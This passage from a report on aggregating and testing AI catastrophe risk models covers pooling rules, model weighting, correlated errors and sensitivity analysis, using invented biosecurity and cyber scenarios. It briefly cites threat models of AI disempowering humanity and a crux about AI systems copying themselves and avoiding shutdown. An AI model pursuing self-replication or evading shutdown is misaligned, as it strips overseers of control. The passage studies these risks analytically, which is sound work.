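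Regret is more useful for deciding. It is the number of extra deaths the policymaker could have averted by choosing the best intervention, if a given risk model is right. If she chooses screening and R is right, she averts 140 deaths instead of the 800 that cyber defence would avert, so her regret is 660. The last column of the table gives the largest regret for each option across the three risk models.

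Company safeguards have the smallest maximum regret. They come first in only one of the three risk models, but in the other two they lead to at most 180 more deaths than the best intervention. A cautious policymaker with no good way to judge which team is right could still choose them.

However, this method gives more influence to risk models with high totals. If R estimated 30,000 deaths instead of 2,000, with the same proportions, the largest regret for company safeguards would rise to 2,700. Cyber defence would still have a largest regret of 2,100, so it would become the cautious choice even though none of the three rankings had changed.

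Assumptions about attackers can also change the result. Suppose 70% of the people stopped by DNA screening find another supplier and do as well as before. Screening then averts only 585 deaths in P and 72 in Q, and ranks below the delay in both. W rises from 0.24 to 0.47 because all three teams now agree that screening is a poor choice. But this agreement comes from the 70% figure, which the organisers gave to every team, so an error in it would make all three wrong.

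### What a shared ranking can decide

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between risk models may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. If every risk model ranks intervention A above B and B above C, a policymaker can choose A even if their estimates of annual damage differ widely.

The invented comparison partly supports this. P's total is five times Q's, but if the options cost about the same, a policymaker who had only those two risk models could choose company safeguards with little risk of a serious mistake. She wouldn't need to know whether the true number of deaths was 5,000 or 1,000.

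Rankings can't show whether an intervention is worth its cost. All three teams rank the delay third, but they disagree about how many deaths it averts. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, the deaths averted by the delay are worth $6.6 billion a year in P, $2.6 billion in R and $1.3 billion in Q. If the delay cost $2 billion a year in lost benefits from AI, it would be worth having if P or R is right, but not if Q is.

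Rankings don't help with thresholds either. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI system expected to cause more than 1,500 deaths a year. According to Q, the company could release its system without safeguards. According to R, closed weights and misuse safeguards would bring expected deaths down to 1,380, so the company could release the system with those safeguards. According to P, they would bring expected deaths down only to 2,650, so the company couldn't release it.

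The same problem arises with published figures. OpenAI's safety policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti estimates 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI-assisted scenario and concludes that it meets this definition. Among the six subject-matter experts who reviewed his work, median expected deaths rose by only 2,000, much closer to that threshold. Righetti and the experts could therefore agree on the best safeguard but disagree about whether OpenAI needed one.

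Jackson and colleagues accept that thresholds may need conservative, upper-bound estimates, even if lower bounds are enough for setting priorities. But lower bounds can also mislead about priorities if the missing scenarios respond differently to safeguards. If R's team had modelled only epidemics and left out cyber attacks, its total would have been 400 deaths, a valid lower bound on the full model's 2,000. DNA screening and company safeguards would each have averted 140 of those deaths, so the team would have ranked them equally. In the full model, company safeguards avert more than four times as many deaths as screening, and stronger cyber defence, which the epidemic-only model can't include, is better than either.

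## Combining and weighting the results

A policymaker who has to compare a risk with a threshold or a cost needs a probability as well as a ranking of safeguards. If several risk models address the same question, an analyst can pool their estimates into one probability. To do so, she has to choose a pooling rule and a weight for each model. Either choice can change the result severalfold when the estimates are small and far apart, as they often are for catastrophes.

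### Two ways to pool probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average. For estimates p₁ to pₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric pool uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst converts each probability to odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies them together with the weights as powers, and converts the result back:

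O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and P = O ÷ (1 + O)

Statisticians also call this the logarithmic pool because it is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

Suppose three risk models put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.3% and 3%, and the analyst weights them equally.

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| All three estimates | 1.10% | 0.21% |
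| Without the 3% estimate | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Without the 0.01% estimate | 1.65% | 0.96% |
| With 0.0001% in place of 0.01% | 1.10% | 0.05% |

The linear pool gives a risk five times as high as the geometric pool. The 3% estimate makes up 91% of the linear total, and dividing the lowest estimate by 100 barely changes the result. In the geometric pool, the lowest estimate has slightly more influence than the highest, because it is a thirtieth of the middle estimate, while the highest is only ten times the middle one.

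A single estimate of zero makes the geometric pool zero, whatever the other estimates are. An analyst who enters a zero for a threat that one risk model doesn't cover would therefore reduce the pooled risk to zero.

### What each rule assumes

The linear pool is correct if exactly one of the risk models is right and each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric pool 3.2%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance is 5.5%, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use that figure.

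AI risk models are rarely such clear-cut alternatives, because all of them could be wrong. An analyst can reserve some weight for that possibility, but she then has to guess the risk in that case. If she reserves 20% of the weight and guesses a risk of 5%, the linear pool in the example rises from 1.10% to 1.88%, and more than half of that total comes from her guess.

The geometric pool suits experts who have each considered everything they know and who know different things. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. Someone who gives a probability of 0.01% should have strong evidence for it, so that estimate can greatly lower the combined probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that the geometric pool combines 0.1% and 50% into about 3%, whereas the linear pool gives 25%.

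This reasoning is less convincing for an estimate that comes from a long chain of premises. If Soares's objection to Carlsmith's method is right, the geometric pool would give a risk model extra influence just because its author split the argument into more steps.

The geometric pool has a useful property called external Bayesianity, which *Combining probability distributions* (2015) lists among the reasons for the pool's popularity. If everyone receives the same new evidence, updating each expert's estimate before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled estimate afterwards. For example, evidence that doubles every expert's odds also doubles the pooled odds. With the linear pool, the two orders usually give different results.

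However, if an analyst pools the parts of a risk separately, the geometric pool can give a total far below the one the experts agree on. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% from novices and 0.01% from skilled attackers, while another gives the same two numbers the other way round. Both think the total is 1.01%. The geometric pool gives 0.1% for each type of attacker, or 0.2% in total, which is about a fifth of the experts' figure. The linear pool gives 1.01% whether the analyst pools the parts or the total. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes this advantage of the linear pool, but prefers the geometric pool when the experts clearly have separate data.

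For AI catastrophes, the linear pool seems the better default for combining the outputs of risk models, and the geometric pool for combining experts' overall judgements. An analyst should still calculate both and tell the policymaker if they lead to different decisions.

Analysts can also pool whole probability distributions, such as the results of Monte Carlo simulations. A linear pool is usually wider than the individual distributions because it includes the differences between them. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, warns that the pool may stay overconfident if the experts are overconfident and too alike. The review also describes trimmed pools, which drop some forecasts before averaging. Trimming is risky for catastrophes, since the most alarming risk model may include a route to catastrophe that the others missed.

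### Weights from observed outcomes

Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging, which has improved weather forecasts. It is a linear pool whose weights depend on how well each model explains past data:

P(event | data) = Σ P(event | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

Here Mₖ is the hypothesis that model k is correct. Its weight given the data, P(Mₖ | data), is proportional to its prior weight, P(Mₖ), times the probability of the data under model k, P(data | Mₖ).

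Weather forecasters can learn these weights quickly because they see the outcome of each forecast within days, but AI risk modellers would learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe. In the three-model example, the probabilities of ten years without a catastrophe were 99.9%, 97% and 74%. Starting from equal weights, the weights would become 37%, 36% and 27%, and the pooled annual risk would fall only from 1.10% to 0.93%. A catastrophe in the first year would instead raise the weight of the model with a 3% annual risk to 91%. The ten-year calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while AI systems are improving.

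*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes two other weaknesses of the method. It assumes that the true model is on the list. If it isn't, the method puts nearly all the weight on whichever model is closest to the truth as data accumulate, even if a mixture would predict better. The weights also depend heavily on how uncertain each team was about its parameters beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, making a parameter's assumed range ten times wider hardly changes the estimate of the parameter but divides the model's weight by about ten. A team that honestly gave a very wide range for, say, the number of attackers could lose most of its influence.

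Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. It doesn't ask which model is true, and chooses the combination of models that best predicts data the models haven't seen. The analyst fits each model to all the observations except one, records the probability it gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation. She then picks the weights, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, that maximise

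(1/n) × Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ × pₖ(yᵢ))

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gave to observation yᵢ when it was left out. Stacking could work for common cyber crimes, which provide many observations, but for catastrophes there are almost none.

Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a caution from Yao and colleagues that a weighted combination of models can't reproduce the truth if the truth isn't such a combination. Suppose one risk model correctly puts the annual risk from lone attackers at 1%, and another correctly puts the risk from organised groups at 2%. If the two risks are independent, the total is just under 3%, but no weighted average can be higher than 2%, however much data is used to set the weights. An analyst should add risks that don't overlap, and average only competing estimates of the same risk.

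### Weights without outcomes

Without observed outcomes to compare the risk models against, an analyst can weight them equally, by expert judgment, or by how accurately they predict testable components, such as how often novices succeed at a laboratory task.

Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate after the results are in. Climate researchers have used them almost everywhere and call the approach "model democracy", although RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, says nobody thinks it is optimal. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because a group that submits three versions of its risk model gets three times the weight of a group that submits one. Organisers therefore have to decide what counts as a separate model.

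A risk model's performance on individual components is some evidence of how much weight it should get, but it can mislead. A model might predict laboratory success accurately and still be badly wrong about how many people would attempt an attack. Climate researchers have a similar problem, because how well a model simulates today's climate is only weakly related to how much change it predicts.

Expert judgement has been used before in AI forecasting. In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (2023), Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, compared forecasts of when AI would have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still useful.

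Eight members of staff judged how likely it was that each of five models had essentially accurate assumptions and methods. They also weighted five forecasts by individuals or groups according to how well calibrated they expected them to be. Epoch AI averaged the staff's weights and used a different pooling rule for each set:

- It combined the models with a linear pool, because each starts from different assumptions and the weight can stand for the chance that those assumptions are right. The pooled median date was 2089.
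- It combined the judgements with a geometric pool, because they already took many considerations into account. The pooled median date was 2045.

The staff disagreed a lot about the weights. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computing power AI would need from comparisons with brains and evolution, had the highest average weight at 50%, but individual weights ranged from 14% to 83%. In the published table, this model gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the model with the second-highest average weight gives 11%. Applying each person's weights to the table produces pooled chances from 16% to 41%.

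Epoch AI warned that the combined dates depended on the weights, and even more on the pooling rule. The rule matters much less for the chance by 2050. With the average weights, the linear pool of the five models gives 29% and the geometric pool 24%. The individual models gave probabilities between 8% and 47%. Estimates of catastrophic risk are often much further apart, so both the weights and the pooling rule could easily matter for AI risk models.

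The review also shows how hard it is to judge a model's quality separately from its relevance. The staff gave a weight of only 3% to a model of when people could simulate an entire human brain on a computer, partly because progress in AI had little to do with brain simulation. A low weight like this doesn't necessarily mean that the model's estimate is bad. Reviewers of AI risk models should first exclude those built for a different question, then weight the rest, preferably before seeing the results.

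### When risk models share their mistakes

Epoch AI's review includes both Cotra's biological anchors model and, as one of the five judgements, the forecast she derived from it. Staff who gave the model a high weight tended to give the forecast a high weight too. Anyone who treated the two as separate confirmation would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of related sources can be worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n risk models are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r. If the variance of each error is σ², the variance of their average is

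(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent risk models would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent risk models:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five risk models with a correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is 2.

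If each of the five risk models is typically wrong by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, the geometric pool will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that factor rises to about 6. These figures also assume that the errors average out to zero. If all five models leave out the same route to catastrophe, pooling them won't correct the omission.

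Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophe models, since that would require knowing the true risks, but there are plenty of reasons to think it is well above zero:

- Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk draws on the survey that he co-wrote.
- SaferAI's nine cyber risk models share a method and two benchmarks, and eight of them rely on simulated experts that all came from one AI system.
- Anterola and colleagues took success rates for steps in their cyber attack from SaferAI.
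- The MTAIR risk model uses Carlsmith's premises, and the forum post's network borrows much of its reasoning from him.

The overlap could grow if more teams use AI systems as experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system's answers reflect its training data. Those data may include published risk models, so a new estimate could partly repeat an old one without citing it.

Climate researchers have studied this problem for longer. Work by Reto Knutti and colleagues, described on RealClimate, found that averaging in more models improves accuracy only until there are about 10 or 15. Accuracy would keep improving if the models were unbiased and independent. Knutti (2010) asked whether the field was ready to move beyond weighting every model equally, and warned that the problem was far from trivial.

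*How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, introduces a later review of the subject by Abramowitz, Knutti and others. The review covers two remedies that AI risk modellers could copy: giving related models less weight and selecting only some of them. Suppose four closely related models estimate a risk of 1% and an unrelated one estimates 0.1%. Weighting all five equally gives 0.82%. Splitting the weight equally between the related group and the unrelated model gives 0.55%, as does keeping only one of the related models.

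Analysts should identify related risk models by checking for shared authors, data, experts and structure, because similar results don't prove a connection. Two independent teams may agree because both are right, and cutting their models' weights would then give accurate models less influence. Reducing the overlap before anyone runs the models would be better still, for instance by having each team consult different experts.

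### When to report the spread instead

The main objection to pooling is that one number hides why the risk models differ. In the previous section's invented comparison, team P thinks the main danger is epidemics started by novices, and team R thinks it is cyber attacks. On average across the three teams' estimates, company safeguards avert 1,063 deaths a year, DNA screening 777, delay 400 and stronger cyber defence 367. The averages rank the interventions in the same order as P does, because P's total is much higher than the others'. A policymaker who saw only the averages would not learn that R considers cyber defence the best option.

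Pooling percentages can mislead too. In the grid example, phishing training cuts expected deaths by 50% in team A's risk model and 16% in team C's, an average of 33%. But the two teams' average expected deaths fall from 480 to 352.5, a reduction of only 27%. Analysts should pool expected deaths before and after an intervention, using the same weights for both, and then calculate the percentage.

One argument for pooling is that policymakers who have to choose will combine the estimates anyway, if only in their heads, and probably less carefully. If the pool is published, others can criticise its weights. This is a good reason to calculate a pooled estimate, but it doesn't justify publishing one without the individual estimates.

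Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases instead of pooling, although they accept that this takes more work. For teams A and C, an analyst could build one risk model of the grid in which the second way in has a 50% chance of existing. This gives the same expected deaths as the linear pool, but it shows explicitly that the second way in may not exist.

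If a larger risk model isn't practical, whether to report a pooled number depends on the decision. An average is useful for a cost-benefit calculation if the risk models answer the same question and the analyst chose the weights in advance. If the risk models support different decisions, the analyst should report the spread first. Suppose a regulator's limit is an annual risk of 1%, and the three risk models give estimates of 0.01%, 0.3% and 3%. The linear pool is above the limit, but the geometric pool and two of the three estimates are below it. Reporting either pool alone would hide that the answer depends on which risk model is right.

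If every risk model omits a danger, neither the average nor the spread of their results will show it. Finding it requires someone to look for missing routes to catastrophe, which is one reason to involve people who didn't build any of the models.

### Who sets the weights

An interested party could change the result substantially by choosing the weights. In the same three-model example, giving 80% of the weight to the lowest estimate and 10% to each of the others produces a linear pool of 0.34%. Giving 80% to the highest produces 2.4%. An AI company that chose the weights could keep its system below the 1% limit without changing any of the risk models.

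Jackson and colleagues recommend building up organisations that can evaluate risk models independently of AI developers. Participants in their workshop mentioned Independent Verification and Validation, an established practice in which a separate organisation checks the work of a system's developer. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one, and into arrangements in which the evaluator's job is to find faults.

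The same safeguards should apply to weighting. The evaluators would set and publish the weights before any team submits results, and nobody would weight their own risk model. This may be difficult because the field is small, and many of the people best qualified to judge an AI risk model have worked on one. Evaluators who are independent of the developers may also rely on the same experts and benchmarks as each other, so an organiser should check for dependence among the evaluators as well as among the risk models.

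## Finding which assumptions drive the conclusions

A risk model may have dozens of uncertain parameters, and a team can research only a few. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result depends on each assumption. The simplest methods take a few minutes of arithmetic, while others require thousands of simulation runs or a working copy of another team's risk model.

### Changing one parameter at a time

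An analyst can vary one parameter across its plausible range, hold the others at their central values, and record how much the result changes. The table applies this method to Righetti's formula for the annual chance of an epidemic. He gives ranges of 0.03 to 3 for attempts per million biology PhDs and 10% to 40% for escalation. For STEM graduates, the table uses a range that runs from a tenth of his central value to ten times that value.

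| Parameter varied | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biology PhDs who try | 0.05% to 1.2% | 0.9% to 3.3% |
| Share of STEM graduates who try | 0.13% to 0.44% | 0.5% to 7.3% |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 0.08% to 0.32% | 0.6% to 2.3% |

Without AI, the motivation of biology PhDs matters most. Righetti also names it as a main source of uncertainty, along with the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. With AI, the motivation of STEM graduates matters far more, so an analyst who tested only the baseline could spend her research budget on the wrong group.

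The method also misses interactions, where two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Righetti raised only STEM graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share who try, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000, whereas adding the two separate increases to the baseline of 2,000 would have given at most 41,000. This interaction matters because both inputs rise in Righetti's AI scenario.

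### Sharing out the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, capture interactions by varying all the parameters at once. The analyst gives each parameter a probability distribution, runs the risk model thousands of times, and divides the variance of the results among the parameters. The first-order index of parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

where Y is the result and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average when Xᵢ has a given value. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of Xᵢ. The total index also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

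Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Suppose that each of the two steps in the invented grid attack is equally likely to have a success rate of 10% or 30%, and that the two rates are independent. With 15 attempts a year and 500 deaths per success, expected deaths per year are 75, 225, 225 or 675, with a mean of 300 and a variance of 50,625.

Learning that the first rate is 10% lowers the average to 150 deaths, and learning that it is 30% raises the average to 450. The variance of those averages is 22,500, so the first-order index is four-ninths. The second rate has the same index, and the interaction accounts for the remaining ninth of the variance. Each total index is therefore five-ninths. Interactions grow as parameters become more uncertain. If each rate were either 1% or 39%, the average would still be 300 deaths, but the interaction would account for 31% of the variance.

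For catastrophes, a few extreme runs can account for most of the variance, so the indices may change every time the analyst repeats the simulation. Using the logarithm of deaths gives steadier indices, but they measure what drives proportional differences in deaths rather than absolute ones. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so in the grid example each step would account for exactly half of the variance and the interaction would vanish. Anyone who reports a Sobol index should say which scale it uses.

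### When parameters move together

First-order indices are hard to interpret if parameters are correlated, as the success rates of different steps probably are for AI-assisted attacks. Suppose the two steps on the grid have the same success rate in 80% of cases. Learning either rate then reveals a lot about the other, and each has an index of 76%, so together they seem to explain 152% of the variance.

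Shapley effects avoid this double counting. They use a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among players in a game. The analyst imagines learning the parameters one after another, records how much of the variance each one removes, and averages over every possible order. If c(u) is the share of variance that disappears when she learns the set of parameters u, the effect of the first of two parameters is

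φ₁ = ½ × c(1) + ½ × (c(1, 2) − c(2))

In the correlated example, this is half of 76% plus half of 24%, or 50%. The effects always add up to 100%. But the analyst has to specify how all the parameters vary together, and there is little evidence about that. The number of sets also doubles with each extra parameter.

Shapley effects can also give credit to a parameter that has no effect on the result. Suppose the result depends only on the first step, but the second step's success rate matches the first's in 80% of cases. The second step then gets 18% of the credit. Measuring its success rate would provide some evidence about the first step, but a safeguard that changed only the second step would not change the result. Shapley effects are therefore more useful for choosing what to study than for choosing a safeguard.

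Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants found "Shapley value stability analysis" promising, since AI risk models can't be checked against past catastrophes. If the parameters keep the same order of importance when the inputs come from different experts, the risk model is at least internally coherent. An organiser could calculate the parameters' effects separately for each expert's answers, then use Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agree.

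Checking whether the parameters keep the same order of importance seems useful, but the result is hard to interpret. The most important parameter in Righetti's formula changes once AI helps novices, but that follows from his assumptions and doesn't indicate a fault. A stable order could arise because all the experts had read the same papers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the real world.

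### Swapping parameters between risk models

An analyst can learn why two risk models disagree by putting one team's parameter values into the other team's structure. Suppose a fourth team, D, models the grid attack with team C's second way in and team B's 40% chance of reaching the controls. The table shows expected deaths for each combination of structure and value.

| Chance of reaching the controls | A's structure | D's structure |
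|---|---|---|
| A's value, 20% | 300 | 660 |
| D's value, 40% | 600 | 1,320 |

The gap between A and D is 1,020 deaths. The value accounts for 300 of them if the analyst changes it first, and 660 if she changes the structure first. Averaging over the two orders, as with Shapley effects, attributes 480 deaths to the value and 540 to the structure. So even if the teams settled their disagreement about the controls, about half of the gap would remain.

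Analysts partly choose where to draw the line between values and structure. D's structure includes a 30% chance of getting in through unpatched software, which A's lacks. Another analyst could say that A has the same structure but sets this chance to zero. As with common inputs, the swapped parameters must mean the same thing in both risk models.

For estimates that multiply the same factors, logarithms give a split that doesn't depend on the order. If expected deaths R are the probability of an event, p, times the deaths it causes, d, then

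ln(R₁ ÷ R₂) = ln(p₁ ÷ p₂) + ln(d₁ ÷ d₂)

With AI, Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year and his reviewers estimate 8,000, a gap of ln(14 ÷ 8) = 0.56 on a log scale. Their annual probabilities of an epidemic are 1.0% and 0.6%, a gap of ln(1.0 ÷ 0.6) = 0.51. The difference in probability therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the log gap in expected deaths, and the difference in deaths per epidemic accounts for the rest.

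This split is approximate because all four figures are medians, which need not multiply together, and because the reviewers could depart from the formula in their final answers. It is also sensitive to rounding. Using the 1.05% in Righetti's tables instead of 1.0% would attribute the entire gap to probability.

The same calculation for two other scenarios gives very different results. Positive numbers mean that Righetti's estimate is higher.

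| Compared with Righetti | Total gap | From probability | From deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, without AI | 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| All reviewers, with AI coaching | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Subject-matter experts, with AI that also helps discover viruses | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.75 |

Without AI, Righetti and the reviewers both estimate 2,000 deaths a year, but only because two disagreements cancel out. In the last row, the six experts' median probability is lower than his (0.8% against 1.3%) but their expected deaths are higher (68,000 against 52,000), so they seem to expect much deadlier epidemics. Anyone reconciling the estimates should therefore ask about probability in the coaching scenario and severity in the discovery scenario.

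Probability can be split further into the number of people who could make a virus and the chance that each of them causes an epidemic. In the coaching scenario, the experts' median estimate is that 350,000 people could make a virus, compared with Righetti's 981,000. But the experts' estimates also imply that each capable person is about 1.6 times as likely to cause an epidemic as Righetti's estimates do, which offsets part of the difference.

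Carlsmith and Soares each multiplied six probabilities, so the gap between their estimates can be divided exactly among those six on a logarithmic scale. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for nearly two-thirds of it.

### Splitting the spread of an ensemble

The climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton (2009) divided the uncertainty in temperature projections among natural variability, differences between climate models, and differences between emissions scenarios. For global temperature, natural variability and model differences mattered most in the early decades, and scenario differences mattered most by the end of the century. Better climate models would therefore reduce uncertainty more in near-term projections than in projections for the 2090s, where it depends largely on how much people emit.

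An ensemble of AI risk models could use a similar split, with parameter uncertainty in place of natural variability:

total variance = variance between scenarios + average variance between risk models in the same scenario + average variance from parameters within a risk model

Suppose teams A and C model the grid attack twice, once with today's AI systems and once with stronger ones that double the number of attempts. A's central estimates are 300 and 600 deaths, and C's are 660 and 1,320. The teams are unsure of their parameters, so each figure is equally likely to be half as large or one and a half times as large. With equal weights, 19% of the variance comes from the scenarios, 27% from the choice of risk model and 54% from the parameters. Comparing only the central estimates would therefore miss more than half of the variance. Gillingham and colleagues found the same problem with projections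 of warming.

The percentages depend heavily on the scenarios the organisers choose. If the stronger AI systems multiplied attempts by ten instead of two, the scenarios' share would rise from 19% to 49%, even though neither team had changed its view of the grid. With only two or three risk models, adding one unusual team could also change the split substantially.

### Uncertainty about Carlsmith's premises

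In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), a health economist writing under the name Froolow examined how uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's premises affects the overall risk. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's structure but omitted the 2070 deadline. He then repeatedly drew a value for each premise from the spread of answers and multiplied the values together.

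Froolow's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The respondents' own overall estimates were much higher, roughly 10% to 50%. He explains that when every step must happen for a catastrophe to occur, one low probability makes the whole risk low. Many combinations of answers include at least one low value, so most simulated worlds are fairly safe.

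The arithmetic is right, but critics disputed the conclusion. As with the MTAIR risk model, the average can be much higher than the median, and a decision should use the average. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* debated whether geometric pooling is a suitable summary here. Forecasts are often combined this way, but one commenter asked what would justify using it to average over possible worlds.

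Froolow borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had studied why we see no alien civilisations by using it to estimate the chance that our galaxy contains none. The average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that chance, because a small probability of a crowded galaxy can raise the average without making an empty galaxy less likely. The MTAIR team argued that the method doesn't carry over to AI, where the chance of catastrophe is itself an average over everything we are unsure about.

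The structure of Froolow's model also drew objections. Like the MTAIR program, his simulation sampled each step independently, although people's answers across steps are probably correlated. One critic argued that allowing for other structures would raise the estimate substantially. Froolow agreed that structure deserved its own study, and later relaxed the assumption about the order in which dangerous AI and a solution to alignment arrive. That lowered the estimated risk by about a third, but the result is little evidence about the effect of the other structural assumptions.

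The survey is still useful for finding which premise matters most. Non-experts gave people roughly even odds of stopping a misbehaving AI system, while self-described experts gave them a one-in-four chance. According to Froolow, this one question appears to explain almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. He also thought it was the best early way to tell a high-risk world from a low-risk one, and that it had received too little quantitative research.

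### Assumptions that change the choice

An assumption can have a large effect on the estimated risk and no effect on which safeguard is best. To test whether it affects the choice of safeguard, the analyst can calculate a switching value, the parameter value at which the preferred safeguard changes.

Without the AI capabilities, the choice between two of the invented interventions from earlier depends on s, the share of the risk that comes from PhDs. Vetting staff at biology laboratories stops half of PhDs and nobody else, while DNA screening stops a fifth of PhDs and half of everyone else. Vetting therefore reduces the total risk by 0.5s, and screening reduces it by 0.2s + 0.5(1 − s). Vetting is better when s is above 62.5%, and in Righetti's baseline s is 74%.

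| Parameter changed | Effect on the estimated risk | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation, from 10% to 40% | Rises fourfold | None |
| Deaths per epidemic, from 100,000 to 10 million | Expected deaths rise a hundredfold | None |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to just over 2% | Rises by about a fifth | Screening becomes better |
| PhDs who try, from 0.3 to 0.15 per million | Falls by more than a third | Screening becomes better |

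If the assumptions were ranked by their effect on the estimated risk, deaths per epidemic would come first and laboratory success last. But for this choice, a trial of how often STEM graduates succeed in the laboratory would be more useful than a better estimate of deaths per epidemic. A government deciding how much to spend on biosecurity overall would still need that estimate.

Switching values don't show how likely a parameter is to cross the line. A value-of-information calculation includes those odds and measures how much better a decision would be, on average, if the policymaker could learn something first:

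value of perfect information = average benefit of the best option in each case − benefit of the option that is best on average

In the invented comparison of teams P, Q and R, suppose each team is equally likely to be right. Company safeguards are then the best choice on average, averting 1,063 deaths a year. A policymaker who knew which team was right would choose company safeguards for P (averting 2,350 deaths a year), DNA screening for Q (240) and cyber defence for R (800). These average 1,130, so knowing which team is right would avert 67 more deaths a year on average.

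A study that revealed only whether R was right would prevent an average of 60 of those 67 deaths a year, worth about $525 million at Righetti's $8.75 million per life. A study that revealed only whether P was right would prevent about three a year, even though P's total of 5,000 is far higher than the others'. The policymaker would keep company safeguards if P were right, and switching to cyber defence if P were wrong would prevent only five more deaths a year on average.

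These figures assume that the study is always correct. If a test of whether R is right gave the correct answer only 80% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the policymaker should still choose company safeguards after a positive result. P could still be right, in which case the stakes are much higher. The test would have to be right about 93% of the time before a positive result justified changing her mind.

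The answer to an important question may also be hard or dangerous to get. Righetti expects uncertainty about attackers' motivation to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about his other parameters. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, while some experts he interviewed thought more than ten people a year intend to use it. He suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to learn more.

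The experts and superforecasters in the larger survey seemed to fall into two camps on escalation, disagreeing over whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. Research that settled this could help an attacker, but the choice between vetting and screening, at least, doesn't depend on the answer.

A value-of-information calculation also gives no value to looking for a danger that P, Q and R all leave out.

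### What people disagree about

People who debate AI risk rarely start from the same formula, so researchers have to find their assumptions by asking them or studying what they say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts.

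For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and discussed their differences online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

The two groups hardly converged. The median concerned participant initially estimated a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard weren't the reason for their changes.

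One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems have dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of its top cruxes to close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Two often-discussed topics, progress on many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes.

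The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Answering one group's questions would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

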